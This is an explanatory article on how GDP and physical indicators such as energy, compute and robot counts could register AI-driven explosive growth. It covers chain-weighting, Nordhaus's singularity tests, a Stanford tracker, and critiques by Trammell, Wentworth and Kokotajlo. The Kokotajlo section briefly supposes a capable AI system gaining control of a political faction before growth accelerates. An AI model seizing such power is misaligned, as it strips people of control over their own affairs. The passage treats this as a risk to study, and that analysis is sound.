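# Physical and computational indicators of explosive economic growth

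## What GDP measures and what explosive growth means

Explosive economic growth means growth about ten times faster than the recent norm. Researchers usually set the threshold at 30 percent a year for world output. World output has never grown close to that fast, and the idea gets attention mainly because some economists and forecasters think that machines able to do nearly all human work could cause it.

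Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), which statistical offices add up in money. An economy growing explosively would presumably also use more energy, run more computers, and have more robots and factories. Physical indicators measure these things in units such as watts, tonnes, machines or operations per second. GDP and physical indicators can show very different rates of growth, mostly because of how statisticians calculate GDP.

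### From prices and quantities to real GDP

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Counting only final products prevents double counting. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour that the baker bought to make it is not counted again. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) describes the same total from the producers' side, as the sum of the value that each producer adds. Haircuts and steel have no natural unit in common, so statisticians use prices to add them up, which makes GDP a measure of value. It is the headline figure of the national accounts, the official statistics of a country's production, income and spending.

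Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when prices rise even if output doesn't. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates it for the United States, and BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives the basic calculation. Suppose people spend $14 on a good whose price index is 112, against 100 in the reference year. Dividing 14 by 1.12 gives $12.50, the real quantity in reference-year dollars. Economists call this step deflation and the price index a deflator.

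BEA sometimes measures a product's real value by counting units. If a product cost 50 cents in the reference year and firms now sell 25 units of it, its real value is $12.50. But BEA has no physical quantities for most of what goes into GDP, because the source data are in dollars. For most goods, it therefore calculates quantity by dividing spending by a price index. The result can be no more accurate than that index, which must also account for changes in quality.

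Adding different goods together is harder, as BEA's handbook shows with apples and oranges. In year 1 people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents, spending $5. In year 2 they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents, spending $9, or 80 percent more. The quantity bought rises 20 percent when valued at year 1 prices and about 6 percent when valued at year 2 prices. Both answers are valid, and BEA takes the geometric mean of the two (the square root of 1.200 times 1.059), which gives growth of 12.7 percent. The result is a Fisher index. The same procedure applied to prices gives a rise of 59.7 percent, and multiplying the two growth factors gives the 80 percent rise in spending. BEA calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results into a long series, a method called chain-weighting. The implicit price deflator for the whole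 economy is nominal GDP divided by chained real GDP, times 100.

BEA switched to this method in 1996. Before that it valued every year's output at the prices of one base year, and the Federal Reserve economist Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, showed how badly that can go. He calculated American growth in 1998 four times over, changing only the base year:

| Prices used | US real growth in 1998 |
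|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Goods whose relative prices fall tend to be the ones whose quantities grow fastest, and computers are the extreme case. Computing power that was cheap in 1998 had been enormously expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices the growth in computer output outweighs everything else. Whelan adds that a finer breakdown of goods would have made the pattern stronger. Measured at 1970 prices, US growth passed the 30 percent threshold in 1998, which was a good year for the economy but not one of explosive growth.

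### Why the share of spending matters

The result of chain-weighting is close to a weighted average. If g is the growth of real GDP, gᵢ the growth in the quantity of good i, and sᵢ the share of total spending that goes to it, then approximately

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

For the shares, Whelan uses the average of the current year and the year before.

Suppose that computers take 5 percent of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Real growth is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2, or 6.9 percent. If computers take only 1 percent of spending, the same doubling gives 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3 percent. (The formula is most accurate for small changes, and a doubling is not small. With the computers' share the same in both years, the full Fisher calculation gives about 5.7 and 2.7 percent.)

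However fast a good's output grows, it adds to real GDP growth only in proportion to the good's share of spending. With the rest of the economy growing at 2 percent, a good that doubled every year would need nearly 29 percent of all spending to lift total growth to 30 percent on the simple formula. If the good's price halves each time its quantity doubles, spending on it does not rise, so its output could double for decades with little effect on total growth. Those who trust GDP here and those who would rather count machines or watts disagree mainly about whether this is a defect of GDP or what a measure of the economy ought to do.

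Chained real figures for the components of GDP do not add up to chained real GDP. Whelan gives the example of an analyst who subtracts real computer output from real GDP for 1996 to 1998 and concludes that the rest of the economy grew by 2.1 percent a year, compared with 3.8 percent for the whole economy. He calls this calculation very misleading because it treats computers as if they still sold at base-year prices. BEA also warns that chained-dollar levels overstate the importance of computers, and recommends current-dollar figures for measuring a component's share of the economy.

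### Stocks and flows

GDP is a flow, an amount of output per year, while the machines in place on a given day are a stock. Investment connects the two. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus new investment, minus depreciation (the value lost to wear and age).

In BEA's worked example, the stock of one type of asset starts at $100. Firms invest $20 and lose $10 to depreciation, so the stock ends the year at $110. The next year they again invest $20, lose $11, and end at $119. The stock grew by 10 percent and then by 8 percent, although investment stayed the same. For a second type of asset, firms invest $5 while $10 wears out, so the stock shrinks from $50 to $45 even though firms are still buying.

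Many physical indicators are stocks, whereas GDP is a flow. Installed computing power and the number of robots at work are both stocks. Energy use is a flow, but the capacity of power stations is a stock. The stock of a new kind of machine can double in a year even if sales are flat, because there were so few machines to begin with. Its growth is therefore not directly comparable to GDP growth. It is fairer to compare a stock with the economy's other capital stocks, or to compare yearly additions to the stock with yearly output.

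### When growth counts as explosive

The 30 percent threshold comes from work on artificial intelligence (AI). *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the GDP of the whole world. Davidson wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a similar range, 20 to 30 percent, to define "transformative" AI. The threshold is roughly ten times the present growth rate and has no special theoretical basis.

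*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30 percent threshold but defines it more precisely. A year is explosive if real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes rebounds, such as an economy that falls from 100 to 70 in a disaster and then grows by 43 percent the next year to return to 100. The paper also specifies that output is as measured by statistical agencies that work under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies and that count new kinds of product. The definition therefore depends on the quality of the statistics as well as on the economy.

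Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a different kind of test based on the order of events, which AI Impacts quotes and compares with historical estimates of world output. He calls a transition a "slow takeoff" if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The label can mislead, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, about six times the present rate. An economy could do this without growing more than 30 percent in any year. A jump from ordinary growth straight to a one-year doubling would not count as a slow takeoff.

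Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. A quantity growing at an annual rate r doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. After ten years, an economy growing at 3 percent is a third larger, and one growing at 30 percent is almost fourteen times as large. News reports of quarterly growth can mislead, because American statisticians publish it as the rate that would result if it continued for a full year. In BEA's example, a rise of 5 percent in one quarter becomes an annual rate of 21.6 percent. Growth of 6.8 percent in a single quarter would appear as an annual rate of 30 percent, but it would not be explosive growth by any of these definitions.

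World growth has sped up before. Davidson lists when it first passed certain rates, using a series David Roodman assembled for Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The doubling times follow from the formula.

| Growth of world output | First passed | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% a year | 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% a year | 1400 | about 230 years |
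| 3% a year | shortly after 1900 | about 23 years |
| 30% a year | never | about 2.6 years |

The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If that pattern continued, the third would come within decades. But output per head in the most advanced economies has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson gives some weight to both records, but more to the recent one when forecasting the near future, because its data are better.

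Our World in Data's series runs from the year 1 to 2025, in "international dollars" that adjust for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. The figures since 1990 come from the World Bank. Earlier figures are extended backwards from these, using growth rates from two databases that build on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. There are no economic accounts for the deep past. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so the growth of world product was mostly the growth of population, and Roodman's early estimates rely on that fact. The world GDP of 1400 is thus largely a population estimate multiplied by a value for output per person, so the long record behind the case for explosive growth already rests on a physical indicator, population.

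The reason to expect another acceleration is a feedback loop. Today more output buys more machines but does not produce more workers, and each extra machine adds less without more people to run it. If AI could replace human labour almost everywhere, more output could buy more labour too, and many standard growth models then predict explosive growth. Opinions differ widely on whether this will happen. In the survey of growth experts that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth per head would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100, though nobody asked them about AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

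### The physical indicators and their three uses

The indicators fall into six groups. Energy use is the broadest, since every machine needs power. Computing power is narrower, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Robot counts cover either yearly installations or the total in use. Measures of physical capital cover factories and machinery in general, including how fast the stock could grow if all its output went into expanding it. Analysts also use remote sensing to estimate economic activity, for instance from the light that towns give off at night. Fast proxies, such as electricity load or freight traffic, are easy to observe and available well before the official accounts.

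People want three rather different things from these numbers, and an indicator that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

Some people want to replace GDP with a physical measure, such as watts or the stock of machinery, because they think it would better capture what matters about an economy of machines than money values do. This is the most ambitious use of physical indicators, and it goes against official practice. The IMF, whose manuals guide national statisticians, accepts inputs as a stand-in for output only as a last resort, because they do not reflect changes in productivity. If a factory learns to make twice as many goods with the same electricity, its electricity use does not show the increase. Anyone who proposes energy as the measure of scale has to answer this objection, or argue that scale is different from output and is the better thing to track.

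Others accept GDP as the measure but want an early signal of where it is going. Official statisticians already use such signals every quarter. Because full data arrive late, BEA extrapolates from its last estimate based on full data, using the percentage change, not the level, of a less complete series that comes out sooner. In its example, a component was $256.70 in the last quarter with full data and the indicator then rises by 20 percent, so the provisional estimate is $308. The case for an early signal is stronger if GDP is not only published late but also responds late to the underlying change. The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities and would come some time after them, so predicting AI from GDP trends is like predicting fossil fuel use from the temperature record. An early signal must move before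 GDP does without raising too many false alarms. Installed computing power could give a false alarm, because it rises during an investment boom whether or not the investment ever pays off.

The third use of these indicators is to check reported GDP when a government may be exaggerating it or its statistical office may lack the means to measure it well. The indicator has to come from a source that the compilers of GDP cannot influence, and its relation to output has to be stable enough that a gap between the indicator and reported GDP suggests an error in the GDP figures. Satellite images meet the first condition almost by their nature, but a ministry's own count of machines or tonnes of steel does not, even though it is in physical units.

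## The case for measuring growth in money values

Any measure of total output has to weight unlike goods, and the physical alternatives to prices give odd results. Weighting by mass makes a tonne of gravel equal to a tonne of microchips, and weighting by energy use ranks an aluminium smelter above a hospital. Prices at least come from people's choices. If two goods sell for $10 each, buyers value one more unit of either at about the same amount.

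Prices also discount goods that nobody wants. A factory that makes a million useless robots adds a million to a count of robots, but it adds little to GDP once their price has fallen to what scrap dealers will pay. (GDP is not perfect at this. It counts a new data centre at what it cost to build, even if the computers inside then sit idle.)

Physical measures of computing can suggest explosive growth that does not occur in the wider economy. Nordhaus (2015) reports in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012, and that supercomputers became 82 percent faster each year between 2007 and 2015. But American productivity grew by only about 1.3 percent a year after 1949 because, in his words, "the economy does not run on bits alone". Cheaper computation did little to produce other things people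 needed, such as food, housing and nursing care.

The last argument for value measures is that a real transformation must eventually appear in them. If machines take over most work, output per worker must rise, income must shift from workers to the owners of machines, or investors must pay more to borrow. It is hard to see how a transformation with none of these effects would count as economic.

### Nordhaus's tests

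The Yale economist William Nordhaus turned this argument into a list of tests. He used "singularity" to mean growth above 20 percent a year, which is lower than the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (K), such as computers and software. Each unit of capital does the work of A units, and A grows at a constant rate h as the technology improves. Output (Y) then grows at

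g(Y) = α[h + g(K)] + (1 − α)n

where n is the growth of the labour force and α is capital's share of income, assuming competitive markets.

What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labour when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is below 1, firms buy more computers as they get cheaper but spend a smaller share of their budgets on them. Capital's share shrinks and growth comes to depend on labour. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent, and output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, with c a constant. Suppose that firms reinvest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at scA − δ, and output at

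g(Y) = h + scA − δ

The growth rate keeps rising because A does, even though the technology never improves faster than h. In Nordhaus's simulation, with constant labour, an h of 10 percent and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. That share rises for decades before growth looks unusual, so he wanted to watch shares as well as growth.

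The 2015 paper applies seven tests to American data:

| What a singularity would look like | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away from them, which cost about 0.1 points of consumption growth a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slightly slower after 1990 than before | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
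| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | The fall slowed from 1.4% a year (1960–1990) to 0.5% (2000–2012) | Negative |
| Real capital rises rapidly relative to output | It fell by 0.5% a year (1960–1990) and 0.2% (2000–2012) | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | From 1990 to 2012 software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% of the stock, while computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Positive |
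| Wage growth speeds up | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Even the two tests with positive results showed slow change. Nordhaus extrapolated the trends and found that capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, and suggested that people worried about one keep applying the tests.

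The two share tests are probably the most useful, as Nordhaus thought, partly because they need no price index. A share is dollars divided by dollars, so it isn't distorted if statisticians misjudge how much computers have improved. The productivity test is more vulnerable to such errors, and some people in Silicon Valley argued that the statistics were missing a productivity boom already under way. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of American information technology, and that whatever helps a business shows up in its measured productivity. If a free internet service helps an airline use its fleet better, for example, the airline's measured productivity rises.

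That left consumers' purchases, about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that if statisticians were understating productivity growth there by 10 percentage points a year, which he thought was surely an upper bound, they would be understating total productivity growth by 0.025 points a year. This looks like a misplaced decimal, since 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent. An error of 0.25 points matters when productivity is growing by 1.3 percent a year, but it is too small to hide explosive growth.

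A revised version, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021), reached the same conclusion. It replaced the tests on capital prices and wages with tests of whether the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and whether the standard accounts miss a growing amount of productivity. The elasticity test should be decisive, but estimates for the whole economy are too close to 1 to establish whether the true value is above or below it.

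Critics mostly accepted the data and questioned the model. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, noted that the data contradicted four of the model's six predictions but argued that other models of a singularity were possible. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* took the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that they used little data, all of it short-run, and a model with very strong assumptions. In that model, machines displace labour gradually and technology improves at a constant rate. If AI learned to do most jobs within a few years, there would have been no slow trend to extrapolate. The tests are therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way in the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

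### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, runs a monthly version of these tests. It launched the tracker on June 10, 2026, as part of a wider set of AI indicators (Stanford Digital Economy Lab 2026), first calling it the Takeoff Tracker and later the Transformation Tracker. The tracker tests for a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, such as one in which output no longer depends on labour.

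The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also drops the productivity missing from the accounts because hardly anyone publishes regular estimates of it, though the lab plans to add its own estimates.

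The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it might move either way. Some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, but later each unit of capital should produce more and more, and the ratio should fall. Nordhaus's formula, Y = cAK, also implies a fall, because K/Y = 1/(cA), which decreases as A rises. The ratio can rise only if statisticians count a better machine as more capital, as they did in his data.

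The edition of July 1, 2026, gives these readings for the United States:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research and development (R&D) as a share of private business assets | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
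| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
| Growth of primary energy consumption | Neutral |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that neither labour nor capital accounts for, so its growth roughly measures how much more efficient the economy has become. The lab itself found "no decisive evidence" of transformation in the twelve readings.

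A statistical procedure assigns the labels, and its details matter. The lab first converts each share s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. On this scale a rise from 40 to 50 percent is as large as one from 90 to 93 percent, so an indicator can keep registering change as it nears 100. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow each deviation from the trend to depend on earlier ones. (Bad years tend to follow bad years.)
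2. Use the fitted model to generate an artificial history, and fit the model again to that. The new trend differs a little from the first, which reflects how uncertain the original estimate was.
3. Simulate the years after 2019 as if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
4. Repeat many times, which gives a range of values that the indicator might have reached by chance. This is a bootstrap.

The lab then compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated averages. It counts a reading at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against it. No indicator was that low in July.

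The ratings are defined so that an indicator that only fluctuated around its 2010 level would rate mild or strong one time in five, and strong one time in twenty. Among twelve indicators, chance alone should therefore produce about 2.4 ratings of mild or strong, including 0.6 strong ones. In July, six indicators rated mild or strong, and two of those were strong. Both counts are higher than expected by chance, but AI is not necessarily the reason.

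Flattening the trend at 2010 means that an old trend counts as evidence if it continues. A share that stood at 40 percent in 2010 and has risen by half a point a year since the 1990s reaches 48 percent by 2026, but the lab compares it with simulations centred on 40 percent. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, and because a share that had been falling must regain lost ground before it counts. Still, the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising well before today's AI. He also warned that "capital income" in these statistics means everything except pay, including depreciation and the income of the self-employed, and that some analysts attribute much of the rise to housing or mismeasurement.

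The mild readings are closer to neutral than the label suggests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in its June edition and mild in July. It gave the same explanation both times, that rates were elevated but not decisively outside the historical range.

### Capital's share along the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the tracker's most unusual indicator. It measures the share of each dollar spent on a product that pays for capital rather than labour, including the capital and labour used by every supplier along the chain.

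Suppose that a robot sells for $100. The firm that assembles it buys $80 of parts, pays $2 in wages and keeps $18 as a return on its own machines. Capital gets 90 percent of what the assembler adds, and the plant looks almost fully automated. But if half of the money spent on parts goes to workers at the suppliers, capital's total is $18 plus $40, or 58 percent. In symbols, the adjusted share of product j is

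κⱼ = kⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼκᵢ

where kⱼ is the part of each dollar of sales that goes directly to capital in industry j, and aᵢⱼ is the part spent on inputs from industry i. Every industry's share depends on its suppliers' shares, so one has to solve the equations together.

A share of 100 percent would mean that no one along the chain was earning wages. The tracker calls this a full self-replication loop, in which machines make machines without human labour. A count of robots cannot show whether this has happened, because it leaves out the people who make the parts. In July the electronics share was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any sector was below a peak it reached earlier this century. Despite heavy spending on equipment during the AI boom, production of that equipment was so far no closer to running without people.

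The share doesn't measure how fast the loop runs. Machines that copy themselves in a year and machines that take twenty years would both score 100 percent, but people who track self-reproduction rates care about the speed. If capital income includes everything that isn't pay, high profits could also raise the share without machines replacing any workers.

### What these measures show late or miss

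The tracker deliberately leaves out leading indicators and measures economic effects, which may come long after their cause. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, describes the usual order for a technology with many uses. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change afterwards. Productivity gains have historically lagged the investment by years. The note finds the evidence of mid-2026 consistent with a buildout, since investment was booming but productivity trends had changed little, even in the sectors most exposed to AI.

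Interest rates are the main exception among value measures, because they can respond to expectations. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In the standard textbook model, expected consumption growth of 30 percent a year would push real interest rates to around 30 percent or higher. Interest rates can give early warning of explosive growth only if lenders expect it.

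The national accounts might never record other effects properly. They have no separate line for AI, and its contribution is spread across the industries that use it. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort measured output. If an AI system did the work of a law firm for a hundredth of the fee, a poor price index could make a large gain look like a decline. American firms also buy much of their computing equipment abroad, and since GDP counts only domestic production, these purchases add to investment but are subtracted again as imports. The tracker also uses only American data, so it could miss a boom in robot factories elsewhere.

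Two of the twelve indicators, primary energy and electricity, measure physical quantities rather than money values. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) defines transformation as a state in which accumulating capital can drive growth on its own. The lab expects the rapidly growing stock of machines to need a lot of energy even if computers become much more efficient. Nordhaus was less sure that energy would matter, because the energy needed per calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers, and efficiency could in theory improve as fast as output grew. The energy readings are also useful in a tracker built mostly on money values because errors in price indexes cannot affect them.

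## The case that GDP can miss an explosion

Some writers argue that GDP could miss a real transformation or register it late. The economist Philip Trammell argues that new goods can hold measured growth down while everything people already buy becomes abundant. John Wentworth, an AI researcher, points out that goods lose weight in GDP as they become cheap. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts that GDP would respond, but thinks it may respond only after the events that matter most.

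### New goods that grow slowly

Real GDP works well as a measure of prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people who get richer buy more of everything in the same proportions. Trammell shows in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that under these conditions, more real consumption always means people are better off, and the order in which goods improve doesn't affect the total. But actual tastes are not homothetic. For example, a billionaire spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a hungry person does.

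In Trammell's simplest example, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances settles into growth of 1 percent a year. The utility a person gets from each good is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ), with θ > 1

where c is the quantity consumed and c̄ is a constant chosen so that consuming nothing gives zero utility. As c rises, the second term shrinks towards zero and utility approaches a ceiling, ū. There is only so much pleasure to be had from apples in a day, or from the same violin performance over and over.

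Chain-weighted growth is then the average of food's 5 percent and quartets' 1 percent, weighted by spending. Food becomes plentiful faster than quartets do, so people value additional food less and less and shift their spending to quartets. If θ is 2, the ratio of food spending to quartet spending eventually halves about every 18 years. Growth is 4 percent when quartets make up a quarter of spending and 3 percent when they make up half, and it keeps falling towards 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had if quartets had never been invented, and they have music as well, but their real GDP falls further and further behind what it would have been.

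If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls again. People then consume only food, in the same quantity as if music had never existed, but their real GDP is lower than it would have been without music. Two economies with identical consumption today can therefore have different real GDPs because their past consumption differed.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) applies the same logic to an economy where machines do all the work. Before automation there is one good, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. Full automation arrives with a second good. For 14 years productivity grows by 30 percent a year, and all the extra capacity goes into the new good, until people spend 66 times as much on it as on the old one. Then progress on the new good stops, and output of the old one doubles every year. Because the old good is 1/67 of spending,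 this adds only 1.5 percentage points to growth. GDP therefore grows more slowly than it did before automation, though it would grow by 100 percent a year without the new good.

Trammell accepts that countries with higher GDP are usually better places to live, and that GDP and living standards have risen together over the centuries, but thinks this is weak evidence about how GDP would rank different possible futures. Suppose that the first good grows at 5 percent a year, the second at 5/2 percent, the third at 5/3 percent, and so on. If people invent n goods, long-run growth is 5/n percent, so more inventions mean better lives and slower growth. Even in this world, countries with higher GDP would be more prosperous, and GDP would rise over time along with living standards.

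Trammell gives two reasons why production of new goods might grow slowly, though production of semiconductors did not. A wider range of products spreads researchers more thinly, so each product improves more slowly. Firms also learn by producing, and a prototype may be harder to scale up than a product they already make in bulk. He shows that these effects could hold growth down, but not how large they are.

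His most extreme model has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free and unlimited on its own date. He compares them to books. Anyone can already open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. People in the model likewise consume unlimited amounts of every good whose date has passed, and spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within a year. A good that is half a year from its date grows at a rate of about 290 percent a year. One that is four days away grows seven times as fast but gets a seventh of the spending, so the two contribute equally to GDP growth. The same is true of every other good on sale, and GDP growth stays constant at 400 percent a year. (The figure depends on the unit of time. If the goods arrive over centuries instead of years, growth is a steady 4 percent a year.)

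Whether GDP misses anything important here is debatable. In the model, output of every old good grows explosively, but utility rises by the same amount each year, so a constant growth rate isn't an obviously bad description. The string quartet example is a better argument against GDP as a measure of welfare, because the invention plainly makes people better off while GDP ends up lower.

Conversely, measured GDP can grow steadily even if the quantity, quality and variety of an economy's output do not grow exponentially. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) shows this in a model of an economy that gains a constant number of new goods per year.

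### Goods that become cheap lose their weight

American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, found this puzzlingly low. He thought that in 1960 the equivalent of a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times the average income, if anyone could have made one.

Wentworth explains the puzzle with an economy that produces 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and raises its output to 15 units. At the old prices, total output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36 percent. Statisticians who value the past at recent prices will therefore give little weight to whatever has become cheap. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least.

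Chain-weighting, which most rich countries now use, weakens this argument but does not remove it. Suppose that every year brass becomes ten times cheaper and its output grows fivefold, while apples stay the same. The Fisher calculation then gives:

| Year | Brass's share of spending at the start | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 102% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% |

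Growth fades even though progress in brass-making doesn't slow. This happens only because people spend less on brass as it gets cheaper. If they bought ten times as much when the price fell tenfold, brass would still make up half of all spending and growth would stay high.

Wentworth infers that smooth GDP growth in the past is almost no evidence that progress in AI will be smooth. He argues that something will always remain scarce, even if only paintings by the old masters, and will dominate GDP after the change, so the curve could look smooth in hindsight despite a huge jump in AI. The table suggests that this conclusion is too strong for chain-weighted GDP. A sudden breakthrough in goods that make up half of all spending would be conspicuous in those figures for a few years. A revolution is much harder to see in GDP if it begins in a small sector, as computing did.

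One commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argued that goods ought to lose weight in GDP when they become cheap, because a price collapses only when people have little use for more of the good. If they still valued more of it highly, its price would fall slowly even as output soared, and it would keep its weight. The commenter's example was wine made in 2058, which nobody can produce at any cost before that year and which then sells for a few dollars, though nobody would call that a revolution. Wentworth largely agreed with the economics but replied that he was writing about forecasting technology, not measuring welfare.

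Another commenter imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot. If it is almost free from the first day, it adds little to GDP and ruins much of the healthcare industry, so measured growth might be negative. This example supports Wentworth's side better than the smartphone does, because the gain is enormous but hardly appears in GDP.

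Wentworth thinks that valuing output at old prices gives the best idea of how strange the future will look from the present. This method put American growth above 30 percent in 1998. Trammell rejects it, using the example of someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At a dollar a litre, they would be worth millions of times the world's yearly output. He thinks the world would be weird and have free orange juice, but its economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense.

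### The decisive events may come first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI could cause this loss and faster growth through different capabilities and with different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

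To speed up the world economy, AI would have to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and firms would have to design new products and build factories for them. But a single very capable system might gain control of a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to GDP.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world output began to grow much faster only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks it was already fairly clear by 1700 whose culture and people would dominate the world. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and doesn't claim that with AI the point of no return must come before growth accelerates.

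Kokotajlo's argument also counts against Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, firms take years to deploy robots and self-driving cars while AI research advances quickly. People see plenty of warning signs, so the takeoff is slow in the sense that Kokotajlo cares about. But growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at around 30 percent, so the takeoff doesn't count as slow under Christiano's test.

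In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo wrote that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before any point of no return, partly because firms could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies. A commenter cited contrary findings by economists that technologies such as steam engines, electric motors and computers can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them.

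If Kokotajlo is right, most physical indicators have the same problem as GDP. Counting factory machines would have given no warning of the conquests, because the conquests came before the factories. Counting ocean-going ships might have worked better, but only if someone had known in advance to count them.

### What willingness-to-pay surveys can repair

A free app adds nothing directly to GDP, however much people like it. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that includes the benefits of new and free goods. They estimate these benefits from how much money people would accept to give up a good, in experiments where the choice can have real consequences. They estimate that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American welfare growth from 2004 to 2017. Better smartphones added about 0.63 points, according to their study of phone cameras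 in a Dutch university laboratory.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used a similar survey to value AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 2,000 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts, from $1 to $500, chosen at random for each person. They estimated from the share who accepted each amount that the average user would need $124.50. The median was about $11, so a minority of users accounts for much of the total value. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year.

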